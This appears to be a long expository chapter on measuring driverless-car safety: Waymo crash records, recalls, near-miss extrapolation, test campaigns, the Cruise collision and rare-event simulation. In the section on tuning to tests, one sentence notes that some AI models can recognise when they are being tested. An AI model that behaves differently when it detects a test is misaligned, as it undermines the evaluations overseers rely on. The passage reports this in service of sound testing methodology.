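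### Objections and Waymo's replies

A common objection is that Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow streets. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo replies that its benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This only partly answers the objection, because a quiet side street and a fast avenue can lie in the same district. Nobody publishes both human and driverless mileage by speed limit, so the size of the remaining bias is unknown.

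Critics also say that the average driver is too easy to beat, as in Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. It points to one stricter comparison, an insurance study over 25 million miles, in which Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those for the newest models, which have better safety equipment. Attentive drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's rate. Crash statistics can't settle whether society should ask for more than that from a machine.

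Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates, since a taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from several companies with those of human drivers and found that occupancy explained about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo has a good reply, which is that its airbags inflate whether or not anybody is aboard, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also down by 82%.

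The record also pools many versions of the software. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price insurance for these cars, Jang treats every release as an abrupt change in the risk. He calculates how much an insurer should rely on a city's own record instead of the average for all cities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four cities he studied scored only between 0.12 and 0.46, even with 116 million miles in total, and there is even less data on a single software version in a single city.

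Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, that dividing them up would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it assesses each release before deployment by other methods. Its two latest updates allow a rough check for a recent decline in safety. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Through June, the figures were 58 expected and 3 actual. Human drivers would therefore have had about 8 serious crashes in those three months, while Waymo recorded none, though police reports still to come could add some. Waymo had roughly 30 injury crashes in the quarter, against about 160 expected of human drivers, which is about the same reduction as in its full record. These figures show no sign of a recent decline, but the effect of a fault in one release could easily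 be too small to show up in a quarter's total.

Waymo supplies the mileage figures. Outsiders can check its crashes against the federal reports, whose identifiers it publishes, but they cannot check the mileage this way. IIHS also used Waymo's mileage, so its study is not independent on this point. An honest mistake is unlikely to matter much, because Waymo would have to overstate its mileage by a factor of 5.6 to hide an average rate of injury crashes, and by a factor of about 19 to hide an average rate of serious ones.

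### Companies that publish no mileage

Federal rules require other companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. IIHS found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. At the average rate in the study, human drivers would have 41 crashes in about 10 million miles. The crash reports don't include the miles Cruise's cars drove, so they don't show whether those cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

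The records do show the mix of crash types. Jang used a language model to sort the written accounts in the federal reports by type of crash, and compared the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was roughly a quarter to a half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was a fifth to just over half as large. But a small share doesn't imply a low rate, because a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

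Rear-end crashes can partly make up for the missing mileage data. Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often in two-car rear-end crashes, since each crash has one car in each role. If how often a car is struck depends mostly on how much it is driven, that count can stand in for its mileage. Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. Without Waymo, by far the largest operator, the ratio was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that it could be anywhere from zero to almost one half. The method also makes a car that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because such a car would be struck more often.

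These reports can also mislead anyone who compares companies. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" finds Waymo's cars and almost no others. Fleets also tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even after slight damage, so towing is a poor sign of severity. The companies also write the accounts of the crashes themselves. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, Jang's language model classified only 7 that way from the written account.

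### A systematic fault behind a good average

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, describes cars from this fleet driving into closed construction zones. On 11 April, one car passed ramp-closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to make its cars better at detecting closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

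Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It estimated that all of them had the defect, and had updated their software by 29 June.

These failures don't affect the comparison with human drivers, because the filing lists no collision and the benchmark excludes freeways. But they show why a low average rate is weak evidence about a fault that every car shares. The cars were prone to fail at certain layouts of signs and cones, but met those layouts too rarely for the failures to add much to an overall rate. A season of roadworks, or an expansion onto more freeways, could have quickly made those encounters more common.

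The failures also came in clusters, five on one day and seven on another, which violates the Poisson intervals' assumption of independence. But because the cars share software, Waymo corrected the whole fleet within two weeks of having the remedy.

Two other recalls had the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but could set off again while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Encounters with school buses and floods make up very little of a year's driving, so a car can handle them badly and still have a very low crash rate.

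### From minor crashes and near misses to severe ones

Severe crashes are so rare that analysts may be tempted to estimate their rate from milder events. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles with safety drivers were already enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in minor-crash rates.

The simplest way to estimate severe crashes from minor ones is to apply the ratio between them in human driving, and Waymo's record is now long enough to test this. In its benchmark, human drivers have one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, which predicts about 10 serious crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes. There were 3, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if that ratio held. The ratio differs because Waymo has a different mix of crashes. Almost half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions,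 compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers, while crashes between vehicles at intersections were far less common (15 against 404). The human ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, but it would underestimate those of a fleet with few minor crashes and an occasional very severe one.

Near misses are even more frequent. Engineers measure them with quantities such as time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds, and the value reaches zero if they hit.

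Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the rarest values in a set of data, provides a way to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the version known as peaks over threshold. The analyst keeps only the encounters with a time to collision below some threshold $u$, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to how far below it they fall. The fitted curve then gives the chance that a near miss goes all the way to zero:

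$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{near miss}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far below the threshold a typical near miss falls. The shape $\xi$ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more extreme, and when it is zero the formula becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$. Multiplying the probability from this formula by the number of near misses per mile gives a crash rate, even when the data contain no crashes.

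According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues estimated crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles using an extreme value model and times to collision from driverless cars' sensors.

The extrapolation is sensitive to the shape parameter. If the shuttle in the business park has 400 near misses with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds in 100,000 miles, and the fitted scale is 0.25 seconds, then a shape of zero makes the chance of a crash in each near miss $e^{-6}$, or about one in 400. The estimate is therefore one crash per 100,000 miles. At the same scale, a shape of 0.1 gives 3.6 crashes per 100,000 miles, and a shape of −0.1 gives one crash per 2.4 million miles. With a shape of −0.2, the curve ends before the time to collision reaches zero, so the estimated chance of a crash is zero.

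With four hundred near misses, the shape parameter is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. Refitting the scale parameter each time narrows the range of estimates, but they still span more than a factor of ten. The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty, because a high threshold includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different curve, and a low one leaves too few events to fit.

More data would reduce these errors, but would not help if crashes and near misses have different causes. Suppose that in all 400 near misses the shuttle detected a pedestrian and braked a little late. The fitted curve describes how late it brakes for people it has detected. It contains no information about a pedestrian whom the sensors miss altogether, because then the shuttle does not brake.

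This calculation also counts any contact, however slight, as a crash. In 41% of the Waymo crashes that the company analysed for severity, the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. Estimating deaths from contacts requires a second extrapolation, with its own assumptions about speed and who is hit. Some dangerous behaviour also produces no near miss. When a car drives fast through an empty construction zone, its time to collision never falls because there is nobody to hit, even though workers might be there the next night.

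## What do test campaigns establish?

Waymo's cars handled closed construction zones poorly, but they encountered them so rarely that a good crash record could not show this. A tester can set out the same signs and cones on a closed road and see within a day how a car reacts. How much a pass establishes depends on how the tester chose the cases.

In statistical testing, the tester draws cases at random from the operational profile, so a run of passes supports a claim about the probability of failure in service. In challenge testing, a person or a search program picks cases because they are hard, so a pass supports a claim about those cases only. In fault injection, the tester deliberately breaks a component, for instance by unplugging the shuttle's front sensor at 20 miles an hour, and checks that the system responds safely. A pass shows that the response works for that fault, but not how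 often sensors fail.

### Random tests of a reactor's software

The Sizewell B nuclear power station relies on software to shut down the reactor in an emergency. Testers put the final version through 5,000 simulated demands, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*. This was to support a claim, with 99% confidence, of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The number of tests follows from the same reasoning as the $3/r$ rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for the higher confidence. If $N$ random tests all succeed, the upper bound on the probability of failure is

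$$q = \frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{N} = \frac{4.605}{5000} \approx 0.0009$$

Each test imitates an event such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and the software receives the temperatures, pressures and flows that would follow. Testers have to know how often each event happens so that they can draw events in the right proportions. They must also ensure that no test influences the next and that a checker (the test oracle) detects every failure (EDF Energy, 2024, slides on the method). Shutdown software meets these last two conditions unusually well. It resets after every shutdown, so each test starts from the same state, and the right response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down.

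The proportions of each kind of demand are harder to get right. Suppose one kind of pump failure makes up 1% of the test demands but 10% of the real ones. Passing fifty tests of that pump failure shows only that the software fails in fewer than about 9% of such cases. That pump failure alone could therefore cause nearly nine software failures per 1,000 real demands, when the claimed limit is one.

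The developers of a later British reactor design proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and perhaps 50,000 on a simulator, according to the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR. Fifty thousand tests without a failure would support a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting the figure that Littlewood and Strigini quoted for Sizewell B's protection system, one in 10 million, would take 46 million such tests. This is one reason British safety cases for such systems don't rest on testing alone. ONR also expects evidence that the manufacturer met the relevant design standards.

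Testers often don't have access to the whole system at once, and at Sizewell B they had the hardware for only one part of it. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what separate tests of the parts imply for the whole, without assuming that the parts fail independently, which Butler and Finelli had found impossible to confirm. For example, a system of three voting units fails only if at least two of them fail. In the worst case, two units share a fault and always fail on the same demands. If each unit has passed 2,500 tests of its own, there have been 5,000 tests that could have revealed the shared fault, so the bound on the system's probability of failure is the same as after 5,000 tests of the complete system.

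Random testing suits a reactor's shutdown software because the software has to act only in emergencies. Most driving is uneventful, so random testing of a car amounts to ordinary driving and takes hundreds of millions of miles to provide evidence of safety. Developers of driverless cars therefore look for hard cases to test.

### Hard cases and the attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo ran the software through more than 13,000 situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the back of a double-parked truck. Staff stage most of the situations on a closed course, with real vehicles or mannequins, and record the car's sensor data. Engineers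 can then make a case harder by changing the speeds and positions of the other road users, and Waymo runs each new version of the software through the cases in simulation. To check the simulation, Waymo repeats about 70 cases on the track with a real car and soft mannequins. The simulation has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do.

Waymo compares the car with a computer model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it arises. The model's response times are based on data from human drivers and are shorter when a danger develops more abruptly. Waymo works out what would happen if the model only braked, only swerved left or only swerved right, and counts the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose one. Researchers put the model in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's action in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, and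 the risk of serious injury fell by 84%. The model is a stricter benchmark than the average driver in Waymo's crash statistics, because no human driver pays attention all the time.

To pass, the car must have no more collisions than the model, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It must meet both requirements in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, in all the vehicle cases combined, and in all the pedestrian and cyclist cases combined, so good results with vehicles can't make up for bad ones with pedestrians. But a single group can contain different manoeuvres. One includes vehicles that turn left across the car's path, turn right across it or drive straight across, so a car could do worse than the model on left turns and still pass.

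Waymo's car passed, but the result is not a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues don't present it as one. They did not weight the cases by how often each occurs, and they avoided adding many in which the model would always or never crash. If a car crashed in 5% of such cases, that figure would depend as much on the selection as on the car. The programme also leaves out sensor failures. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) treats system failures as a separate condition in which the car's safety has to be demonstrated, and this is where fault injection belongs.

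### From passes to a failure rate

To turn test results into a failure rate, an assessor can use the earlier sum of frequency times chance of failure, with an extra term for situations that nobody listed:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{\text{listed } i} f_i\, p_i \;+\; f_{\text{new}}\, p_{\text{new}}$$

Here $f$ stands for a frequency per mile and $p$ for a chance of failure.

Test campaigns are an efficient way to measure the risk from listed hazards. If a child runs in front of the shuttle once every 10,000 miles, then 3 million miles of driving contain about 300 such encounters. A tester who stages 300 of them on a track, with a realistic spread of distances and speeds, and sees no failure learns as much about this hazard as 3 million miles of driving would show. The same method works for a whole list of hazards. If the shuttle has to avoid somebody once every 200 miles, then 15,000 trials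 without a failure, staged in the proportions in which the encounters occur, would show with 95% confidence that the shuttle fails in listed encounters less than once per million miles.

But the trials don't measure the last term, which may be the largest. Waymo measured the gap in its own library by reviewing 419 events from road tests in those two cities. In each event, a test driver had taken over, and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have crashed while responding to someone else's action. For 106 of the events (25%), the library contained no similar case. Almost half of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added cases to fill the gaps, but it would need a new set of road events to measure how much was still missing.

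### Estimating what nobody listed

There is a way to estimate the gap from a single log. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If a log contains $n$ observations, and $N_1$ types appear in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

The reason is that $N_1$ of the $n$ observations in the log have a type that appears nowhere else, so each of them would be new to somebody who had seen only the other $n-1$. If type $i$ has probability $q_i$, the expected value of $N_1/n$ is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}$, which is exactly the probability that an observation belongs to a type missing from $n-1$ others.

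Suppose the shuttle logs 500 encounters in 100,000 miles in which it had to avoid somebody. The engineers sort them into 40 types, and 12 of these types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 12/500, or 2.4%. The shuttle has an encounter every 200 miles on average, so a new type turns up about once every 8,300 miles.

That is the frequency $f_{\text{new}}$, but the engineers still need the chance of failure, $p_{\text{new}}$. The log gives some indication, because all 40 types were once new to the shuttle and it injured nobody on those first encounters. If the types still to come are no harder, the $3/n$ rule puts the chance of failure in a new type below 7.5%, which allows up to one injury per 110,000 miles. Even under this rather generous assumption, the failure rate allowed for unlisted situations is nine times what 15,000 failure-free trials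 would allow for the listed ones.

The estimate of 2.4% is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate can be as high as about $0.618/n$. With 500 encounters, the typical error can be up to 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. A crude 95% upper bound is 18%, or a new type every 1,100 miles. A log 100 times as long would cut the margin between the estimate and the upper bound from about 16 percentage points to 1.6.

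The answer also depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into types. The log will contain few types that appear only once if "pedestrian steps out" is a single type, but many if a child behind a van and a child behind a hedge count as different types. A system can also encounter a situation once and still handle it badly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to situations that are in the data but too thinly covered to rely on.

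Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, classify a failure as new if no existing fix would deal with it. They count only new failures, not new situations that the system handles well, so their method estimates the product $f_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{new}}$ directly. Their main result is a bound that holds at every check simultaneously, with whatever overall confidence the developer chooses. A developer can therefore recalculate the bound every week and stop testing as soon as it is low enough, without the repeated checks increasing the chance of passing by luck.

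In its basic form, their method needs random draws from real use, as the Good-Turing estimate does. A library of hard cases doesn't meet this requirement, because a type that appears only once in it may simply be one that the testers found tedious to stage. They also extend the method to draws from a different distribution, but the developer then has to know how that distribution differs from real use.

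### Tuning to the test

When a system fails a test, developers fix the fault and run the test again. Koopman argues in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) that a system that reaches a perfect score this way is free only of the faults that the test suite can find. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, after the insects that survive a pesticide because they are resistant to it.

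Suppose a car fails 30 of 1,000 cases, and its engineers work on the software until it passes all 1,000. Passing 1,000 randomly drawn cases would normally put the failure probability below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but that calculation doesn't apply here because the engineers fitted the software to these cases. If the car then fails 20 of 1,000 new cases from the same source, the repairs have cut the failure rate from about 3% to about 2%, a much smaller improvement than the perfect score would imply.

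How much a test campaign improves safety by finding faults to fix depends on how many faults there are. Suppose one car has 100 faults that each cause a failure once per million miles, and another has 10,000 faults that each cause a failure once per 100 million miles. Both cars fail once every 10,000 miles, but fixing 50 faults halves the first car's failure rate and cuts the second's by only 0.5%. Koopman expects driverless cars to resemble the second car, with a long tail of rare problems.

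The usual remedy is to tune the system on one set of cases and score it on a second set that the engineers have never seen. Once an engineer has examined a failure in the second set and fixed it, that case becomes part of the tuning set and has to be replaced. The rule for British reactor software is stricter. If the software fails during statistical testing, the manufacturer must correct it and restart the test count from zero.

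It also helps if someone other than the developer writes the tests. For British reactors, the operator or its agent carries out extra confidence-building tests after the manufacturer has finished its own. An outsider doesn't know which cases the engineers had in mind and has less to lose if the system fails. But outsiders may overlook the same unusual situations as the developer. Even a secret test provides weaker evidence if the system can recognise it as a test, as some AI models can.

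Waymo's programme shows what a developer gives up by following this advice. Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed library because it lets them compare one release with the next, and Waymo can also use it to check individual changes during development. Both uses are sensible, but they expose the library to the wear that Koopman describes. The new cases that Waymo keeps adding from the road are therefore better evidence than the old ones, at least the first time Waymo tests the software on them.

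### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman walking against the signal had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at almost 19 miles an hour and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

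Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and included the firm's analysis in a filing to a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. First, the software misidentified where the car had hit her. It used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the impact, but the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it pulled over because it had registered a side collision. Second, the map had the edge of the outermost lane wrong. The car was already in that lane and had no need to move, but the map error kept the software from treating the place as a suitable one to stop.

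Random test driving would have taken a very long time to find this fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, estimates that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. The fault still matters, because a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average.

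An ordinary collision-avoidance test could also have missed it. Waymo's published measures are whether the car makes contact and how badly the impact is likely to injure somebody. On those measures, a car that hits a mannequin and stays put scores the same as one that hits it and drags it down the road. (Waymo may well test behaviour after a crash in another programme.)

Compared with an attentive driver, the car would have fared differently in each half of the accident. Exponent thought that a reasonable human would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical, citing a calculation in Exponent's report which implies that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. There is no dispute about the second half, as even Exponent says that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven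 on without investigating.

A simple test would probably have been enough, in which the tester lays a soft mannequin low in the lane, lets the car run into it, and keeps recording after the car stops. The tester doesn't need to think of the Nissan, because a person can end up on the ground in front of a car in many other ways, for instance by falling off a bicycle. The recall report describes the defect in these general terms. According to Koopman, Cruise's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and the full chain of events was certainly improbable. A list of such chains will always have gaps, but testing what the car does whenever somebody is lying in front of it covers many of them at once.

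Fault injection could also have found it if the tester had fed the software false information, such as a wrong position for the person or a wrong lane edge, and checked that the car still stayed where it was. Breaking parts would not have revealed the problem, because Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that contributed. These tests are easy to propose with hindsight, but an engineer could have arrived at them beforehand by asking, for each decision the car makes after a collision, what would happen if that decision were wrong. For example, pulling over would be the wrong decision if someone were under the car.

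Cruise corrected the software, and according to the recall report, the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. This is the one case the engineers were certain to tune for, so it is weak evidence of how the car would behave in the next one. Tests with mannequins in other positions, at other speeds and on other streets would be better evidence, particularly if someone outside the company chose the conditions.

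Such trials could also check Exponent's explanation, which rests on a single accident. A tester can run the same collision four times, with the person's position right or wrong and the map right or wrong. If Exponent is correct, the car should drive off only when both are wrong. Crash records can rarely separate two causes this way, because nobody controls what else differs between crashes. A tester can hold everything else constant and, by using a mannequin, run the trials in an afternoon instead of waiting tens of millions of miles for another injury.

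Kusano and colleagues report that some conflicts can't be staged on a test track, either because high speeds make them too dangerous or because they need a light-rail train or an intersection that the site doesn't have. For those cases, Waymo generates the sensor data by computer as well.

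## How does simulation estimate failures too rare to test for?

When a computer generates both the traffic and the sensor data, a tester can put driving software through millions of encounters without endangering anyone. In plain random (Monte Carlo) simulation, the tester draws these encounters at random from the operational profile and uses the share of runs that end in failure to estimate the failure probability. This works well for common failures but is extremely slow for rare ones.

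If the true probability of failure is $p$, then $N$ runs contain $Np$ failures on average, and chance typically moves that count by about $\sqrt{Np}$ either way. The relative error $\varepsilon$ is the second number divided by the first:

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{Np}}{Np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a probability of one in 100 million to within 10% therefore takes about 10 billion runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At one second per run, one processor would need 317 years and a thousand processors almost four months. The developer would have to start again after a software update. By the $3/r$ rule, 300 million runs without a failure would be enough to show that the probability is below one in 100 million.

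### Drawing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling saves most of this effort by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let $P(x)$ be the true probability of situation $x$, $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it, and $F(x)$ the system's chance of failing in it. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

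$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)$$

The expression on the right is an average over the tester's draws from $q$, in which each failure counts as $P(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. If the tester draws a situation 1,000 times too often, each failure in it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The formula is correct for any $q$ that gives nonzero probability to every situation in which the system can fail.

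Suppose each run simulates one encounter between the shuttle and a pedestrian, and only two kinds of encounter can end in a failure.

| Encounter | True frequency | Chance of failure | Contribution to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out at the last moment | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 per million |
| Low sun blinds the camera | 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 3 per million |
| All others | The rest | 0 | 0 |

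The true failure probability is 4 per million. Engineers who suspect both hazards might make half of their runs last-moment encounters and a quarter low-sun encounters. In 10,000 runs they would see about 50 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and 750 of the second kind, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.25 = 0.00004. Their estimate would be

$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002 + 750 \times 0.00004}{10{,}000} = 4 \text{ per million},$$

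with a standard error of about 4%. Plain simulation would need 130 million runs to do as well.

Now suppose the engineers haven't thought of the sun. They make half of their runs last-moment encounters and draw the other half from the operational profile. They again see about 50 last-moment failures, but there is a 98.5% chance that they see no low-sun failure. They would then estimate about 1 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. The true value is far outside this interval, but they can't tell that from the results. In the other 1.5% of cases, a single low-sun failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 per million. The method is still correct on average, but that is little help to engineers who run it once. With ten times as many runs, they would still have an 86% chance of missing the low-sun failures, and their interval around the wrong answer would be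 narrower.

About 5,000 of the runs came from the operational profile. If none of those failed because of the sun, the $3/r$ rule limits such failures to 600 per million. This bound is valid but not very useful, because it is 150 times the true total. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound is valid for a limited number of runs. Such bounds also become wide when a rare run can have a large weight.

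*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on simulated overtaking that produced this error. To decide which moves by the surrounding cars are dangerous, a sampler predicts the tested car's response using a simpler stand-in model. The researchers built a sampler around an overcautious stand-in and used it to test a less cautious car. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate from plain simulation, because the sampler left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious car.

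The researchers then combined three stand-ins, one normal, one aggressive and one cautious, and got the right crash rate for all three cars they tested. One of those cars was an easy test because it was identical to one of the stand-ins. Plain simulation needed 70 to 157 million runs per car. The combined sampler needed 27 to 36 times fewer, and 43 to 46 times fewer after the researchers adjusted the mixture to each car. For much rarer crashes, plain simulation would need too many runs to be used as a check, so an error in the estimate would go unnoticed.

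### Finding a good sampler

The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in their true proportions. Every failure would then have the same weight, $p$, and one run would give the exact answer. Building this sampler requires knowing $p$ already, but the cross-entropy method comes closer to it in rounds. The program draws a batch of runs, scores each for danger, for instance by its smallest time to collision, and keeps the worst 1%, even if none of them is a failure. It then adjusts the sampler to make runs like these more likely, using the weights $P/q$ to keep them in their true proportions. After enough rounds, the worst runs are real failures. The tester draws a fresh batch from the final sampler and calculates the weighted estimate as before. (Cross-entropy is a measure of the mismatch between the ideal sampler and the one in use.)

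Multilevel splitting doesn't need weights. It breaks a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The levels for the shuttle could be shrinking distances to the pedestrian. The tester starts 10,000 runs and saves the state of each one that comes within the first distance. The program then restarts copies from those saved states, with new random movements from there on, and counts how many reach the next distance. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, eight levels lead to an event with a probability of one in 100 million:

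$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_8 = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^8$$

With 10,000 runs per level, the tester makes 80,000 runs instead of billions. The relative error would be about 8.5% if the runs were independent, though it is larger in practice because many copies share the same beginning.

Copies are useless if the simulation has no randomness after the start, because they all end the same way. A related method, subset simulation, instead makes small changes to the starting conditions of the surviving runs. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests in industry, practitioners say they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with very many variables remain difficult.

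Neither approach reliably finds encounters with a low sun. A first batch of 10,000 random encounters has only a 10% chance of including one. If it doesn't, the following rounds concentrate on pedestrians who step out later and later, because those are the dangerous encounters the program has sampled.

### Six cars on Interstate 80

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system. Earlier studies had tried it on lane changes and car-following with only two variables. The simulation recreated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with six cars. A neural network drove the car under test, and the other five cars followed networks trained to imitate drivers filmed on the same road. Each run had about 500 variables, including the cars' starting positions and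 speeds and 404 numbers that determined how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set fraction of a second.

The researchers compared the learned sampler with plain simulation for a version of the car that used laser sensors but no camera. The figures are dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Learned sampler, 100,000 runs |
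|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

For the same number of runs, the learned sampler was more precise than plain simulation for the rarest events and no better for the most common ones. O'Kelly and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation.

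The last column leaves out the 500,000 runs used for learning (100 rounds of 5,000). With all 600,000 runs, plain simulation would have had a standard error of about 4.6 in the first row, roughly half that of the learned sampler, so it would have been the better choice for this car. The learned sampler did better on a version of the car that drove with a camera, where learning took only 20,000 runs, and it should gain more as events get rarer.

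The learned sampler's estimates also look slightly low. They were below the largest plain simulation's in seven of eight cases (four thresholds for each of two versions of the car), and in two of those the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. Estimates for different thresholds reuse the same runs, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, and the pattern may be chance. It could also occur because the sampler neglected a region where failures occur.

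The danger score influenced which accidents the sampler found. The researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which is closer to the sides than to the front and back. Sideswipes therefore got the lowest scores, and the sampler produced many of them.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes another way to create dangerous traffic. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. Here the program controls the surrounding cars and learns which of their moves lead to a crash with the tested car. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this because most runs end without a crash, and when a crash does happen, only a few of the hundreds of decisions in the run contributed to it.

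Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when nothing another car did could matter and joins the remaining moments together. A twenty-second run might shrink to the three seconds in which a car starts to cut in. The reward for a crash then applies directly to the decisions that led to it.

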